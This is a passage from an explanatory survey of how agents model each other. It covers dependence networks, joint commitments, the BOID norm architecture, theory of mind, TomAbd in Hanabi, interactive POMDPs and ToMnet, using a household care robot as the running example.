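In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the agent assumes that others want what it would want in their place. It then needs no information about their rewards, but it can misjudge those whose needs differ from its own. For example, a robot might bring Ana to the charging dock when she looks tired. The paper suggests using the assumption as a first guess when an agent meets someone new, and combining it with methods that learn the other's rewards from behaviour.

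## Representing dependence, joint commitments and norms

The considerate robot in the last section relies on a list of things Ana might want, which the designer wrote before training. A BDI agent can instead keep a record of what each agent around it wants and can do, and update that record as it runs. This requires little modeling of the other agents' mental states. For example, the robot can tell that Ana needs help with a jar on the top shelf if it knows that she wants the jar and can't reach it, even if it doesn't know what she believes about it.

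### Who needs whom

A dependence network is a record of this kind. Sichman, Conte and colleagues (1994), in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks*, based it on a theory of social power by Cristiano Castelfranchi, one of the co-authors. For every agent it knows, the reasoning agent stores that agent's goals, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and its plans. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, use these lists to define dependence. Agent $i$ depends on agent $j$ for goal $g$, written here as $D(i,j,g)$, if:

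- $i$ has the goal $g$ and at least one plan for it
- $i$ can't carry out any of these plans alone
- at least one of the plans includes an action that $i$ can't perform and $j$ can.

Two agents can depend on each other for the same goal or for different ones:

$$\text{mutual: } D(i,j,g) \land D(j,i,g) \qquad \text{reciprocal: } D(i,j,g) \land D(j,i,g'),\ g \ne g'$$

Mutual dependence leads to cooperation, because both agents want the same result. Reciprocal dependence leads to an exchange of favours.

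Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, gives the example of a research laboratory. These are the goals and skills that matter for three of its members:

| Agent | Wants to | Can |
|---|---|---|
| ag5 | write a paper on multi-agent systems | write the text |
| ag6 | review a signal-processing paper and a software-engineering paper | analyse telecommunications papers, typeset in LaTeX |
| ag7 | review a telecommunications paper and a software-engineering paper | analyse signal-processing papers, typeset in LaTeX |

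Agent ag6 reasons as follows:

1. To review the signal-processing paper, someone has to analyse it. ag6 can't, but ag7 can, so ag6 depends on ag7.
2. Nobody in the laboratory can analyse the software-engineering paper, so ag6 sets that goal aside as unachievable for now.
3. ag7 wants to review a telecommunications paper, which ag6 can analyse and ag7 can't. The dependence is therefore reciprocal.
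4. ag6 repeats the calculation with the plans it believes ag7 has. The result is the same, so ag7 should recognise the dependence too and won't need convincing.
5. ag6 proposes that ag7 analyse the signal-processing paper in return for an analysis of the telecommunications paper.

ag5 is less lucky. Its paper needs typesetting, which both of the others can do, but neither needs anything from ag5. In Sichman's simulation, both refuse because ag5 has nothing to offer, and ag5 falls back on a less important review that it can do alone. Then ag8 joins the laboratory. It knows LaTeX and wants to write the same paper as ag5 but has no plan for doing so, so it accepts ag5's proposal.

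When an agent can choose between partners, it prefers mutual dependence to reciprocal dependence, because a partner who wants the same result has no reason to take its share and leave. This ranking doesn't measure how much each side gives, so analysing a five-page paper in return for the analysis of a two-hundred-page thesis would count the same as an even exchange.

### Adopting and delegating goals

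For the exchange to work, ag7 must adopt one of ag6's goals, that is, take it on because ag6 has it. Castelfranchi's theory, as Sichman and Demazeau summarise it, uses dependence to explain why an independent agent deals with others, and power to explain how it gets them to adopt its goals. If ag6 depends on ag7, then ag7 has power over ag6, whether or not either agent knows about it. For example, Ana may depend on the robot to smell gas without having thought about it.

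The laboratory agents are not benevolent, so they adopt another agent's goal only when doing so helps them achieve one of their own. A household robot built this way would refuse to bring Ana tea, since she has nothing it needs. Its designer has to give it another reason to adopt her goals, such as a standing goal of helping her or a rule that she has authority over it. The choice affects when the robot stops helping. A robot that obeys Ana will put the biscuits back on the top shelf if she tells it to, while one with a goal of helping her may refuse if it judges that doing so would not help her.

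An agent delegates when it relies on another agent's action as a step in its own plan. It may ask the other agent to act, but in Castelfranchi's account it doesn't have to. If Ana fills and boils the kettle every day at four, the robot can plan to use the leftover hot water without mentioning it to her. The plan is fragile because Ana hasn't agreed to anything, so she has no reason to tell the robot if she is going out that day.

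### Joint persistent goals

Teams avoid this problem by committing to each other. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate through signs and rules but aren't a team. If one turns off the road, the others have no reason to care, whereas members of a convoy would want to know why.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, set out to define such a commitment formally. It isn't enough to take the definition of one agent's commitment to a goal and replace the agent's beliefs with mutual beliefs. A team mutually believes something if every member believes it, every member believes that every member believes it, and so on (the next section discusses such nested beliefs). Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Hector J. Levesque et al.'s On Acting Together*, explains that mutual beliefs are the same for every member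 by definition, so they can't describe the case in which one member privately discovers that the goal has been reached or is impossible.

The solution is the joint persistent goal, which Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, sets out in full. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve $p$, relative to a condition $q$ that makes $p$ worth achieving, if:

1. The members mutually believe that $p$ is currently false.
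2. They mutually know that they all want $p$ to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each of them will hold $p$ as a *weak achievement goal* until they all mutually know that $p$ is achieved, impossible or irrelevant (because $q$ is false).

A team member holds $p$ as a weak achievement goal if it believes that $p$ is false and wants it to be true. It also holds this goal if it has privately discovered that $p$ is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this mutually believed, which amounts to a duty to tell the team.

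Suppose Ana and the robot are making dinner because her daughter is coming. Here $p$ is that dinner is ready and $q$ is that the daughter will be there to eat it. While Ana is in the garden, her daughter phones to cancel. If the robot had only its own goal of making dinner, it could stop without telling Ana, and she would go on picking herbs for nothing. With a joint persistent goal, the robot may stop cooking but has to tell Ana why. It would also have to tell her if it found that the oven was broken.

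A team forms a joint persistent goal when one member sends a request and every other member confirms it. A single refusal prevents the goal from forming. Even before everyone has confirmed, a member that has sent or confirmed the request must tell the others if it learns that the task is pointless.

Reaching mutual belief is difficult if messages can get lost. When the robot sends Ana a text, it doesn't know that she has read it until she replies, and she doesn't know that her reply arrived until the robot answers, and so on without end. Real systems have to work with less than mutual belief, for example by repeating a message until someone acknowledges it.

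### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal commits a team to a result but not to a way of achieving it. Ana and the robot could both be sincerely trying to make dinner while Ana takes the fish out of the freezer and the robot, which is planning to serve chicken, puts it back.

The SharedPlans theory, by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, also requires agreement on the method. In Tambe's summary, a group has a full SharedPlan for an activity if its members mutually believe that:

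- each of them intends that the group carry out the activity
- they are following the same recipe, meaning the same set of steps and constraints.

Each step must also have a member or subgroup with a full plan for it. The other members must believe that this plan exists and intend that it succeed, but they don't need to know its details. Ana can leave the roasting to the robot without knowing what temperature it uses. In practice, groups rarely have a full SharedPlan. They usually have a partial one, with some steps or responsibilities undecided, and fill in the rest as they go.

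The theory uses an individual attitude towards other agents' actions, called *intending that*, instead of a joint attitude like the joint persistent goal. Ana intends to make the sauce, and she also intends that the robot roast the chicken. Her second intention gives her a reason to keep the oven free and to mention that the timer is broken.

The two theories therefore explain communication differently. With a joint persistent goal, the robot tells Ana that the potatoes are peeled because the commitment requires it to report the end of a joint task. Under SharedPlans, the robot has to work out that boiling the potatoes comes next and that Ana can't start until she knows they are ready. This takes more reasoning, but the same reasoning can also lead it to report other useful information, such as the broken timer.

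### What STEAM added in practice

Tambe combined the theories in a program called STEAM, after an earlier system had failed in some embarrassing ways. In that system, simulated helicopter pilots coordinated through rules that programmers had written for particular situations. As the teams and missions grew, situations arose that nobody had foreseen:

- A scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited forever for its report.
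- A commander finished fighting and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position.
- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but didn't tell anyone, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

In STEAM, some plans belong to a team instead of an individual. Members jointly commit to a team plan before starting it, then build up commitments to its steps, much as in a SharedPlan. The designer also states how the plan depends on each member's role. For example, a plan to wait while a scout surveys the area requires both the scout and those waiting, so if the scout crashes, the team infers that the plan has failed and replans or goes home. Members only need to track whether a teammate still intends to do its part, not how it does it.

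These rules dealt with all nine of the failures that Tambe lists. A second helicopter domain, in which escorts protect troop transports, reused all 283 of STEAM's rules and needed no new ones for coordination. A simulated football team used only 110 of them, partly because the players couldn't reliably recognise when a teammate's pass had failed, and so couldn't reliably report it.

STEAM differs from the theories mainly in that its agents don't always tell each other everything. They weigh the resources and risk involved in sending a message against the likelihood of the team losing coordination and the harm that would do. Tambe compared these agents with "cautious" ones that always communicated and "reckless" ones that rarely did. The cautious teams sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as the STEAM teams, and the simulation couldn't run in real time with more than six or seven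 cautious agents. In the attack missions, the reckless team got stuck on the way. In one transport mission it succeeded with only one or two messages, but it failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

This is good evidence that agents should choose what to report, but weaker evidence that a general theory of teamwork is better than rules for particular situations, because all three teams used STEAM. For that comparison, Tambe relies on the earlier system's failures and an estimate that reproducing STEAM's communication by hand could take hundreds of special-purpose rules.

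### What a message does to the hearer

A duty to tell is useful only if the message changes the agent that receives it. Early standards for agent communication defined messages by the mental states of the sender and receiver. For example, the sender of a "tell" message had to believe its content. But nobody could check whether an arbitrary program met this condition, because there was no agreed way to determine what the program believed.

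Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, avoid this problem by defining messages for one language, AgentSpeak, where beliefs and goals are specific entries in the program. They define each message by what the hearer's interpreter does with it:

| Message | Effect on the hearer |
|---|---|
| tell $b$ | Adds the belief $b$, labelled with the sender's name, and an event that can trigger plans |
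| untell $b$ | Removes the sender from the sources of $b$, and deletes $b$ if no source is left |
| achieve $g$ | Adds the event `+!g`, as if the hearer had acquired the goal $g$ |
| unachieve $g$ | Adds the event `-!g`, which can trigger a plan for dropping the goal |
| ask-if $b$ | Makes the hearer reply with "tell" if it believes $b$ and "untell" if it doesn't |

Before any of this happens, the hearer tests whether the message is socially acceptable. The designer writes this test, which might check whether the sender is trustworthy or has authority over the hearer. If the message fails, the interpreter discards it.

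In their example, a robot in a helicopter sees that a fire is spreading south and tells the commander on the ground. The commander adds the belief `spreading(south)`, labelled with the helicopter robot's name. This triggers a plan that sends an "achieve" message to the firefighting robot nearest the south side, asking it to take up a position there. The firefighter now has a goal event, and depending on the plans in its library, it could go, refuse or report that it is busy.

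After a "tell", the hearer knows who said it, but after an "achieve", the formal rule gives the hearer a goal of its own without recording that someone else wants it. If Ana sends the robot `achieve tea` and the robot runs out of tea bags, the goal itself doesn't show whom to inform. The programmer can fix this by putting Ana's name in the goal or by writing plans that report on its progress, which Vieira and colleagues also show how to do. But the robot then represents what Ana wants only because a programmer added it.

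### When nobody declares a goal

All these methods assume that agents say what they want. Sichman's agents announce their goals, actions, resources and plans when they arrive, and they never deliberately give false information. Agents form teams by exchanging requests and confirmations. Ana doesn't announce her goals and plans, and if she listed them in the morning, the list would be out of date within hours.

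Ana's abilities are easier to record than her goals because they change more slowly. If she couldn't reach the top shelf yesterday, she probably can't today. The robot could therefore still use a dependence network to identify where she is likely to need help, if it gets her current goals from another source, such as the goal recognition methods described later. It would also need a way to correct its mistakes about her abilities. Sichman's agents can answer a proposal by saying that it rests on a false belief about what they can do, and Ana will no doubt do the same if the robot wrongly assumes that she can't open a jar.

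Norms can help when nobody has declared a goal. If a house rule forbids vacuuming between two and four, the robot can avoid disturbing Ana without knowing whether she is asleep.

### BOID and the order of attitudes

A basic BDI agent has no separate place for such a rule. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, add obligations as a fourth component beside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of rules of the form "if $a$, then $b$". The agent starts with a set of observations and applies one rule at a time, adding the rule's conclusion unless the set already contains its opposite. When no more rules apply, the set is called an extension, and it contains the goals that the agent passes to its planner.

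When two rules conflict, the one that the agent applies first blocks the other. The order of the components therefore decides the outcome. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, show this with an agent that is going to a conference in Washington:

- **Intention:** go to Washington.
- **Obligation:** in Washington, take a cheap room.
- **Desire:** in Washington, stay close to the conference.
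- **Beliefs:** a cheap room there won't be close, and a close room won't be cheap.

Suppose the order is beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires (BIOD). The agent adds the trip and then the cheap room, because of the obligation. It returns to its beliefs after each step and concludes that the room won't be close to the conference. This blocks the desire for a close room, so the agent stays in a cheap room far away. With the order BIDO, the desire comes before the obligation. The agent adds the close room, concludes that it won't be cheap, and never applies the obligation.

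There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that begin with beliefs, because an agent that puts its desires before its beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. We can compare the six using another case from Dastani and van der Torre, in which an agent intends to attend a conference, is obliged to pay a debt, wants a holiday and can afford only one of these:

| Order | First choice | If that falls through | Type |
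|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | conference | debt | social, keeps to its intentions |
| BIDO | conference | holiday | selfish, keeps to its intentions |
| BOID | debt | conference | social |
| BODI | debt | holiday | social |
| BDIO | holiday | conference | selfish |
| BDOI | holiday | debt | selfish |

The agent has to work out the whole extension before committing to it, because breaking one obligation can create another. Broersen and colleagues use an example from earlier work, in which Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. A norm requires him to tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. If Al compares only the two tasks, he overlooks the harm of letting Bob down without warning, which may matter more than the task itself.

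In this architecture, a "social" agent puts obligations before desires and a "selfish" agent does the reverse, whoever benefits. Suppose a care company obliges its robots to leave at five, and Ana's robot has a desire to stay until she has eaten. The robot leaves if it is social and stays if it is selfish. The architecture doesn't represent Ana as someone with goals of her own, and Broersen and colleagues say that other agents matter in it only through norms and social commitments.

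Giving all obligations the same priority is also crude, since few people would want the robot to treat a rule about fire doors and a rule about coasters as equally important. Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing the components into smaller groups, so that some obligations come before some desires and others after them. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) develop the architecture further to make explicit an agent's reasons for adopting and prioritising goals. The designer still needs a basis for deciding which norms should come first.

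### Choosing norms by the values they promote

Values could provide that basis, but a norm usually doesn't specify which value it serves. The ban on vacuuming between two and four presumably protects Ana's rest. If she is away for the weekend, the robot could vacuum at three without disturbing her, but it can't infer this from the rule alone. Nor can it infer whether broken glass on the floor justifies an exception. A value ranking like those described earlier would help only if someone had linked the norm to rest and the broken glass to safety.

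In *Engineering Socially-Oriented Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, Montes describes a method, developed with Carles Sierra, for linking norms to values by calculation. The designer chooses a value and writes norms with adjustable numbers, such as the length of a time limit. A program then searches for the numbers that best promote the value, scoring each set of norms by the outcomes it is likely to produce in the group.

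The method also estimates how much each norm contributes, using the Shapley value from game theory. This is the average improvement from adding the norm, across all the orders in which the norms could be added. Suppose Ana shares the robot with a neighbour, and the fairness of the arrangement is scored from 0 to 1. Without any norms the score is 0.2. A daily limit per person raises it to 0.6, a rule that urgent requests go first raises it to 0.3, and the two together raise it to 0.9. The limit adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.5. The rule about urgent requests adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.2. A designer who tested each norm only on its own would underestimate both contributions.

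Another measure shows how compatible two values are, based on how much norms that strongly promote one interfere with the other. For instance, the best norms for fairness might leave Ana with less of the help that keeps her healthy. This is useful to know in advance because people often agree on a list of values before noticing that the values conflict.

In practice, the designer has to define the possible norms from scratch for each new situation. To deal with this problem, Montes and colleagues developed the Action Situation Language, in which people write norms as if-then rules. A program turns the rules into a game and analyses how agents are likely to act. The designer can then add or remove a rule and see what changes. Montes reports that the language can represent several standard scenarios from policy research.

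The results depend on the numerical measure of the value and on the predictions about how people will behave. If the fairness score counts only hours of robot time, the search will treat an hour of chatting and an hour of urgent care as equal. The predictions need to take into account what the people in the group want. Ana's neighbour may respond to a daily limit by calling every request urgent, and a program that doesn't account for this will overestimate how fair the arrangement is under the limit.

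## Modelling what another agent believes

The robot can avoid waking Ana by following a rule about quiet hours, but to track whether she knows that the biscuits have moved from the tin to the cupboard, it needs a belief about what she believes.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Logicians write $B_i\,p$ for "agent $i$ believes $p$". With $r$ for the robot and $a$ for Ana, the robot's view of the situation is:

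$$B_r(\text{biscuits in cupboard}) \qquad B_r B_a(\text{biscuits in tin})$$

The second statement reads "the robot believes that Ana believes that the biscuits are in the tin". It doesn't contradict the first, because it is about Ana, not the biscuits. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In the test's story, Sally puts a ball in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves the ball to a box. From about the age of four, most children say that Sally will look in the basket. Younger children tend to choose the box, where the ball is.

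The order of a theory of mind is the number of beliefs nested inside the agent's own. The statement about Ana is first-order. A second-order statement, $B_r B_a B_r\,p$, is about what Ana thinks the robot believes. The robot may need a second-order belief too. If Ana assumes that the robot knows where the biscuits are and would tell her if she were looking in the wrong place, she will take its silence to mean that she is looking in the right place. The mutual belief in the definition of a joint persistent goal requires beliefs of every order.

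In practice, the first two orders of theory of mind seem to matter most. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) simulated agents that traded with each other. Agents with a first-order theory of mind offered better trades, and second-order agents did better still because they considered the competing offers that others might make. Orders beyond the second brought diminishing returns.

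### Theory or simulation

The robot could predict where Ana will look by applying general rules about people, such as "someone who wants a thing goes to where they believe it is". Philosophers and psychologists call this the theory account of how humans understand each other. On the rival account, simulation, the robot would set aside its own beliefs, load the ones it thinks Ana has, and run its own interpreter to see which plan it would choose. It would then need no general rules about how people choose what to do, a point made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*.

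Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009), in *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, built a theory version and a simulation version for virtual characters that help train people for tasks like firefighting. In both, a character stored the beliefs, rules and goals that it attributed to others. The theory version also had explicit rules for how other agents combine these into actions, while the simulation version passed them to the character's own reasoner. Harbers and her co-authors preferred simulation. Montes, Luck and colleagues, in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming*, list the advantages of simulation as a lighter program, reusable code and more flexibility with agents that aren't BDI programs.

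Simulation can mispredict an agent that doesn't reason like the simulator. A robot that never gets tired would predict that Ana will climb the stairs for her glasses as readily as it would. With a theory, the programmer can add a rule about tiredness, but only if they think of it.

An agent can also use a theory of another agent in reverse, reasoning from the behaviour it wants to see to the beliefs that would produce it. *Modelling Animal Behaviour Based on Interpretation of Another Animal's Behaviour* (Bosse, Memon and Treur, 2007) simulates this with a predator and its prey. The predator is an ordinary BDI agent. It wants to eat the prey if it believes the prey is alone, forms the intention to kill it if it also believes the prey is weak, and attacks if it believes the prey is slow.

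The prey has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, some of which are about the predator's. It also believes a list of statements about what each of the predator's attitudes depends on. One rule turns these into new desires:

$$\text{desire}(\neg X) \ \land\ \text{belief}(X \text{ depends on } Y) \ \rightarrow\ \text{desire}(\neg Y)$$

The prey starts with the desire that the predator not kill it. Killing depends on the intention to kill, so the prey desires that the predator not have this intention. The intention depends on the predator not believing that the prey is aggressive, so the prey desires that the predator believe it is aggressive. This belief depends on what the predator sees. The prey therefore intends to act aggressively, provided that the predator is watching its gestures, and does so when an attack is imminent. By the same reasoning, it calls other animals so that it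 won't look alone, and it runs fast.

This shows little more than that BDI concepts can describe both an agent's own mind and its model of another's. The prey's theory is correct because the programmers copied it from the predator's rules. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the model only against the literature they had based it on. They also left the first few moments out of the second simulation because otherwise the predator would have killed the prey before it could react.

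The method doesn't distinguish between helping and manipulating. Suppose the robot wants Ana to stay off the stairs, and she climbs them only when she believes her glasses are in the bedroom. The robot could change her belief by bringing the glasses down or by lying about where they are. The backward rule produces the same desire in both cases, so something else in the robot has to rule out the lie.

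### Working back from an action to a belief

The prey already knows what the predator believes. Usually an agent has to infer this, and the most available evidence is the other agent's actions. If Ana takes an umbrella, she probably believes that it is raining, so a robot in a room without windows can learn about the weather by watching her.

This kind of inference is called abduction. Deduction goes from "if it rains, Ana takes an umbrella" and "it is raining" to "Ana takes an umbrella". Abduction uses the same rule but goes from "Ana takes an umbrella" to "it is raining" as a possible explanation. Unlike deduction, it can reach a false conclusion from true premises, since Ana might be returning the umbrella to a neighbour.

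To automate abduction, a programmer supplies a set of facts and rules $T$, a list of facts that the program may assume (the abducibles), and some constraints describing what can't be the case. An explanation of an observation $Q$ is a set $\Delta$ of abducibles for which:

$$T \cup \Delta \models Q \quad \text{and} \quad T \cup \Delta \text{ breaks no constraint}$$

The first condition says that $Q$ follows from $T$ and $\Delta$ together.

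TomAbd, an extension of Jason built by Montes and her co-authors, combines abduction with simulation. Its programs contain a few kinds of clause that ordinary Jason programs don't have. Theory-of-mind clauses state what others believe, for example that a player believes a card is blue if it is blue and in someone else's hand. Impossibility clauses state constraints, for example that no card has two colours. Other clauses list the abducibles, and others state which action each agent will choose in which circumstances.

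To take another agent's viewpoint, a TomAbd agent $i$ replaces its own program $T_i$ with the part of it that it thinks agent $j$ believes:

$$T_{i,j} = \{\,p \mid T_i \models \text{believes}(j, p)\,\}$$

The agent can then apply the same step to $T_{i,j}$ to find what $j$ thinks $k$ believes, and so on to any order. It builds each viewpoint when it needs it and discards it afterwards, which saves a lot of memory. In a group of five, an agent that stored every viewpoint permanently would need 4 records for the first order, 16 for the second and 64 for the third.

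### One hint in Hanabi

Montes and colleagues tested TomAbd on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Every card has one of five colours and a rank from 1 to 5. The team tries to build a stack of each colour in rank order, starting with the 1. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see everyone's hand except their own.

On each turn, a player does one of three things:

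- **Play a card.** If it is the next card in its stack, the team scores a point. If it isn't, the card is lost along with one of the team's three lives.
- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points to every card in a teammate's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token.

The game ends when all the stacks are complete, which is worth 25 points, or one round after someone draws the last card. A team that loses all its lives scores 0.

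Because tokens are scarce, good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose the red stack has reached 3, and Alice tells Cathy that Cathy's rightmost card is her only red one. Cathy can reason that Alice would be unlikely to use a token on this hint unless the card could be played now, which would make it the red 4.

To follow the algorithm, imagine that the team's strategy allows a hint for only two reasons: the card can be played now, or it is a 5, which the holder shouldn't discard because there is only one 5 of each colour. Cathy's program responds to the hint like this:

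1. **Adopt the actor's viewpoint.** The program saves a copy of Cathy's beliefs and keeps only those that Alice shares. Alice can see the stacks and the hand of the third player, Bob, so these facts stay. She can't see her own hand, so what Cathy sees there goes.
2. **Look for explanations.** The program tries to prove that the strategy tells Alice to give this hint. The proof needs the colour and rank of Cathy's card, which Cathy doesn't know. Both are on the list of abducibles, so the program assumes whatever would complete the proof. It finds two explanations: the card is the red 4, or it is the red 5.
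3. **Check them from the actor's viewpoint.** Nothing that Alice can see rules out either explanation, so both survive.
4. **Check them from the observer's viewpoint.** The program restores Cathy's own beliefs. Cathy can see that Alice herself is holding the red 5 without knowing it. Cathy can't have it as well, so the program discards the second explanation.
5. **Store the rest.** The remaining explanation becomes a new impossibility clause, which states that Cathy's rightmost card can't be anything but the red 4. The program also stores the result of step 3, for the next time it takes Alice's viewpoint.

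Cathy plays the card on her turn. If a later hint gives her all the information in a stored explanation, the program deletes the explanation.

An agent can also act when several explanations remain. By default, it checks which action its strategy selects under each remaining possibility, and acts only if that action is always the same. In an example from the paper, a player knows that one of her cards is a 3 and infers from a teammate's move that it is either blue or white. The blue and white stacks have both reached 2, so she can safely play the card without knowing its colour.

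### What the test showed

For each team size, Montes and colleagues ran 500 games with this mechanism and 500 without it, dealing the same cards both times. The players followed simple conventions that Montes and her co-authors based on those of an online community, and used only first-order theory of mind. These were the averages:

| Players | Score without | Score with | Points per hint without | Points per hint with |
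|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.57 | 18.61 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 12.52 | 17.97 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11.23 | 16.50 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 9.23 | 14.42 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

A player who takes hints literally needs two, one for colour and one for rank, to be sure what a card is. This limits such players to about half a point per hint, and only the teams with the mechanism did better on average. Explaining a teammate's action took hundreds of milliseconds, which is fast enough for a card game.

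The scores are still well below those of the best Hanabi program that Montes and colleagues cite, which averages 24.6 by combining reinforcement learning with hand-written rules. Montes and colleagues were not trying to find the best strategy, and their scores are similar to those of other programs that use only rules, which rarely average more than 20.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the teams without the mechanism used the same conventions, which people developed for players who infer more from a hint than it literally states. When a player on one of those teams gave a hint meant to suggest a play, nobody understood the suggestion. A fairer baseline would have been a team with a strategy designed for players who take hints literally. The results do show that the mechanism recovers the information the conventions are supposed to carry, using general code that contains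 nothing about Hanabi.

All the players in these games were copies of the same program, so each knew exactly which strategy the others were following. In *Combining Theory of Mind and Abduction for Cooperation Under Imperfect Information*, Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) state that an earlier version assumed this, and also assumed that the agents share a complete vocabulary for describing the game and perceive it without error. They warn that a player who departs from the strategy could harm the team by leading others to misread its actions. If Alice hinted "red" for a reason that wasn't in the rules, Cathy might play the wrong card and lose a life.

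Ana has no published strategy, so someone would have to write rules for when she opens tins and takes umbrellas. The robot's conclusions about her beliefs could be no better than those rules.

Hanabi also doesn't test for false beliefs like the one in the biscuit example. Players lack information, but hints are always true and nobody moves a card without the other players seeing. In the 2022 version, an agent could attribute a belief to someone else only if it held that belief itself, so the robot could represent that Ana doesn't know the biscuits are in the cupboard, but not that she still thinks they're in the tin. The published clauses for the later version have the same form. A programmer could presumably add a rule that people believe things are where they last saw them, but the experiments don't show how well this would work.

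TomAbd infers beliefs but not desires or values, which is its biggest gap for a household robot. Montes and her co-authors leave other mental states to future work. This hardly matters in Hanabi, because all the players have the same goal and know it. With Ana, the robot has to know what she wants before it can infer anything about her beliefs. If she opens the tin because she wants a biscuit, she probably thinks there are some inside, but if she wants an empty tin for her buttons, she probably thinks there are none.

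### Planning with several models of another agent

An agent that is unsure of another agent's goal and beliefs can assign a probability to each combination of the two. Interactive POMDPs do this for agents that maximise reward.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent doesn't see the current state. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, and uses them to update a probability for each state it might be in. These probabilities are called the agent's belief. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extend this belief to cover other agents, including their preferences, capabilities and own beliefs.

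They do so by enlarging the state. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the definition for an agent $i$ that is dealing with one other agent $j$:

$$IS_{i,0} = S \qquad\qquad IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1} \quad (l \ge 1)$$

Here $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_{j,l-1}$ is the set of possible models of agent $j$ at level $l-1$. At level 0, agent $i$ considers only the physical world. At level 1, it also considers what $j$ might believe about that world, and at level 2, what $j$ might believe about $i$.

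Suppose it is teatime, so the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that Ana wants a biscuit and a 20% chance that she wants a tin for her buttons. It has no idea where she thinks the biscuits are. Then she opens the tin:

| Ana wants | Ana thinks the biscuits are in the | Probability before | Chance that she opens the tin | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a biscuit | tin | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
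| a biscuit | cupboard | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| an empty tin | tin | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| an empty tin | cupboard | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The robot calculates the last column by multiplying the two columns before it and dividing each product by the sum of the products, which is 0.5. The probability that Ana has a false belief about the biscuits rises from 0.5 to 0.74, so telling her about the cupboard is probably helpful. If the robot had considered the two goals equally likely, the same observation would have left that probability at 0.5.

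In this example, the chances that Ana opens the tin are made up. In an interactive POMDP, the robot can calculate them by working out what Ana would do if she planned well under each model. This takes much more computation if Ana in turn has models of the robot, because the robot has to solve the planning problem in each of those models first. With ten candidate models at every level, a robot that reasons at level 3 has 1,000 models to consider at the lowest level. Even ten is a drastic simplification, since a belief can be any probability between 0 and 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that the nesting could in principle go on forever, so a practical agent has to stop at some level.

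*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation by predicting the other agent's actions as if that agent could see everything. At level 0, the agent treats the other's actions as random. At each higher level, it assumes that the other reasons at one of the lower levels and plans accordingly. This is much simpler because the model of the other agent doesn't include beliefs about the physical world. But the predicted action then depends on where things really are, so a robot using this method would expect Ana to go straight to the cupboard.

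An accurate model of Ana's mind also doesn't give the robot a reason to help her. The definition allows an agent's reward to depend on other agents' beliefs, but it usually depends only on the physical state. With such a reward, the robot could know that Ana is searching in the wrong place and do nothing, unless the designer also rewards it for her success, as in the methods for considerate agents described earlier.

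### Learning to model agents by watching them

Both TomAbd and interactive POMDPs need a designer to describe how other agents make decisions. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to work this out from behaviour. During training it observes many different agents, so that it learns to form an impression of a new one quickly. It has three parts:

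- The character network reads the agent's past episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers, $e_{\text{char}}$.
- The mental state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode and produces a second set of numbers, $e_{\text{mental}}$.
- The prediction network combines both with the current state $x$ to predict what the agent will do next, which objects it will take and where it will spend its time.

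The prediction for the next action is a policy, $\hat\pi(\cdot \mid x, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$. For Ana, $e_{\text{char}}$ might reflect that she usually has tea at four, and $e_{\text{mental}}$ that she has just looked in the cupboard, although the numbers carry no such labels.

The agents that ToMnet observed were mostly reinforcement learners in mazes on an 11 by 11 grid. Each maze contained four objects, and each agent preferred one of them. In one experiment, some agents were blind, some could see only nearby squares and had no memory, and others had both sight and memory. ToMnet was tested on agents it had not been trained on. The reported loss implies that it gave the correct next action, out of five, a typical probability of about 33% without the character and mental state networks, 42% with only the character network, 38% with only the mental state network and 48% with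 both.

ToMnet also separated the agents with sight but no memory into two groups that its designers hadn't noticed. One group followed the walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

For a version of the Sally-Anne test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that had to visit a star before collecting their preferred object. An agent would pass the object on its way to the star, and when it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened within two squares of the agent, the agent saw it and usually didn't turn back. If the object was further away, the agent went back to where it had last seen it.

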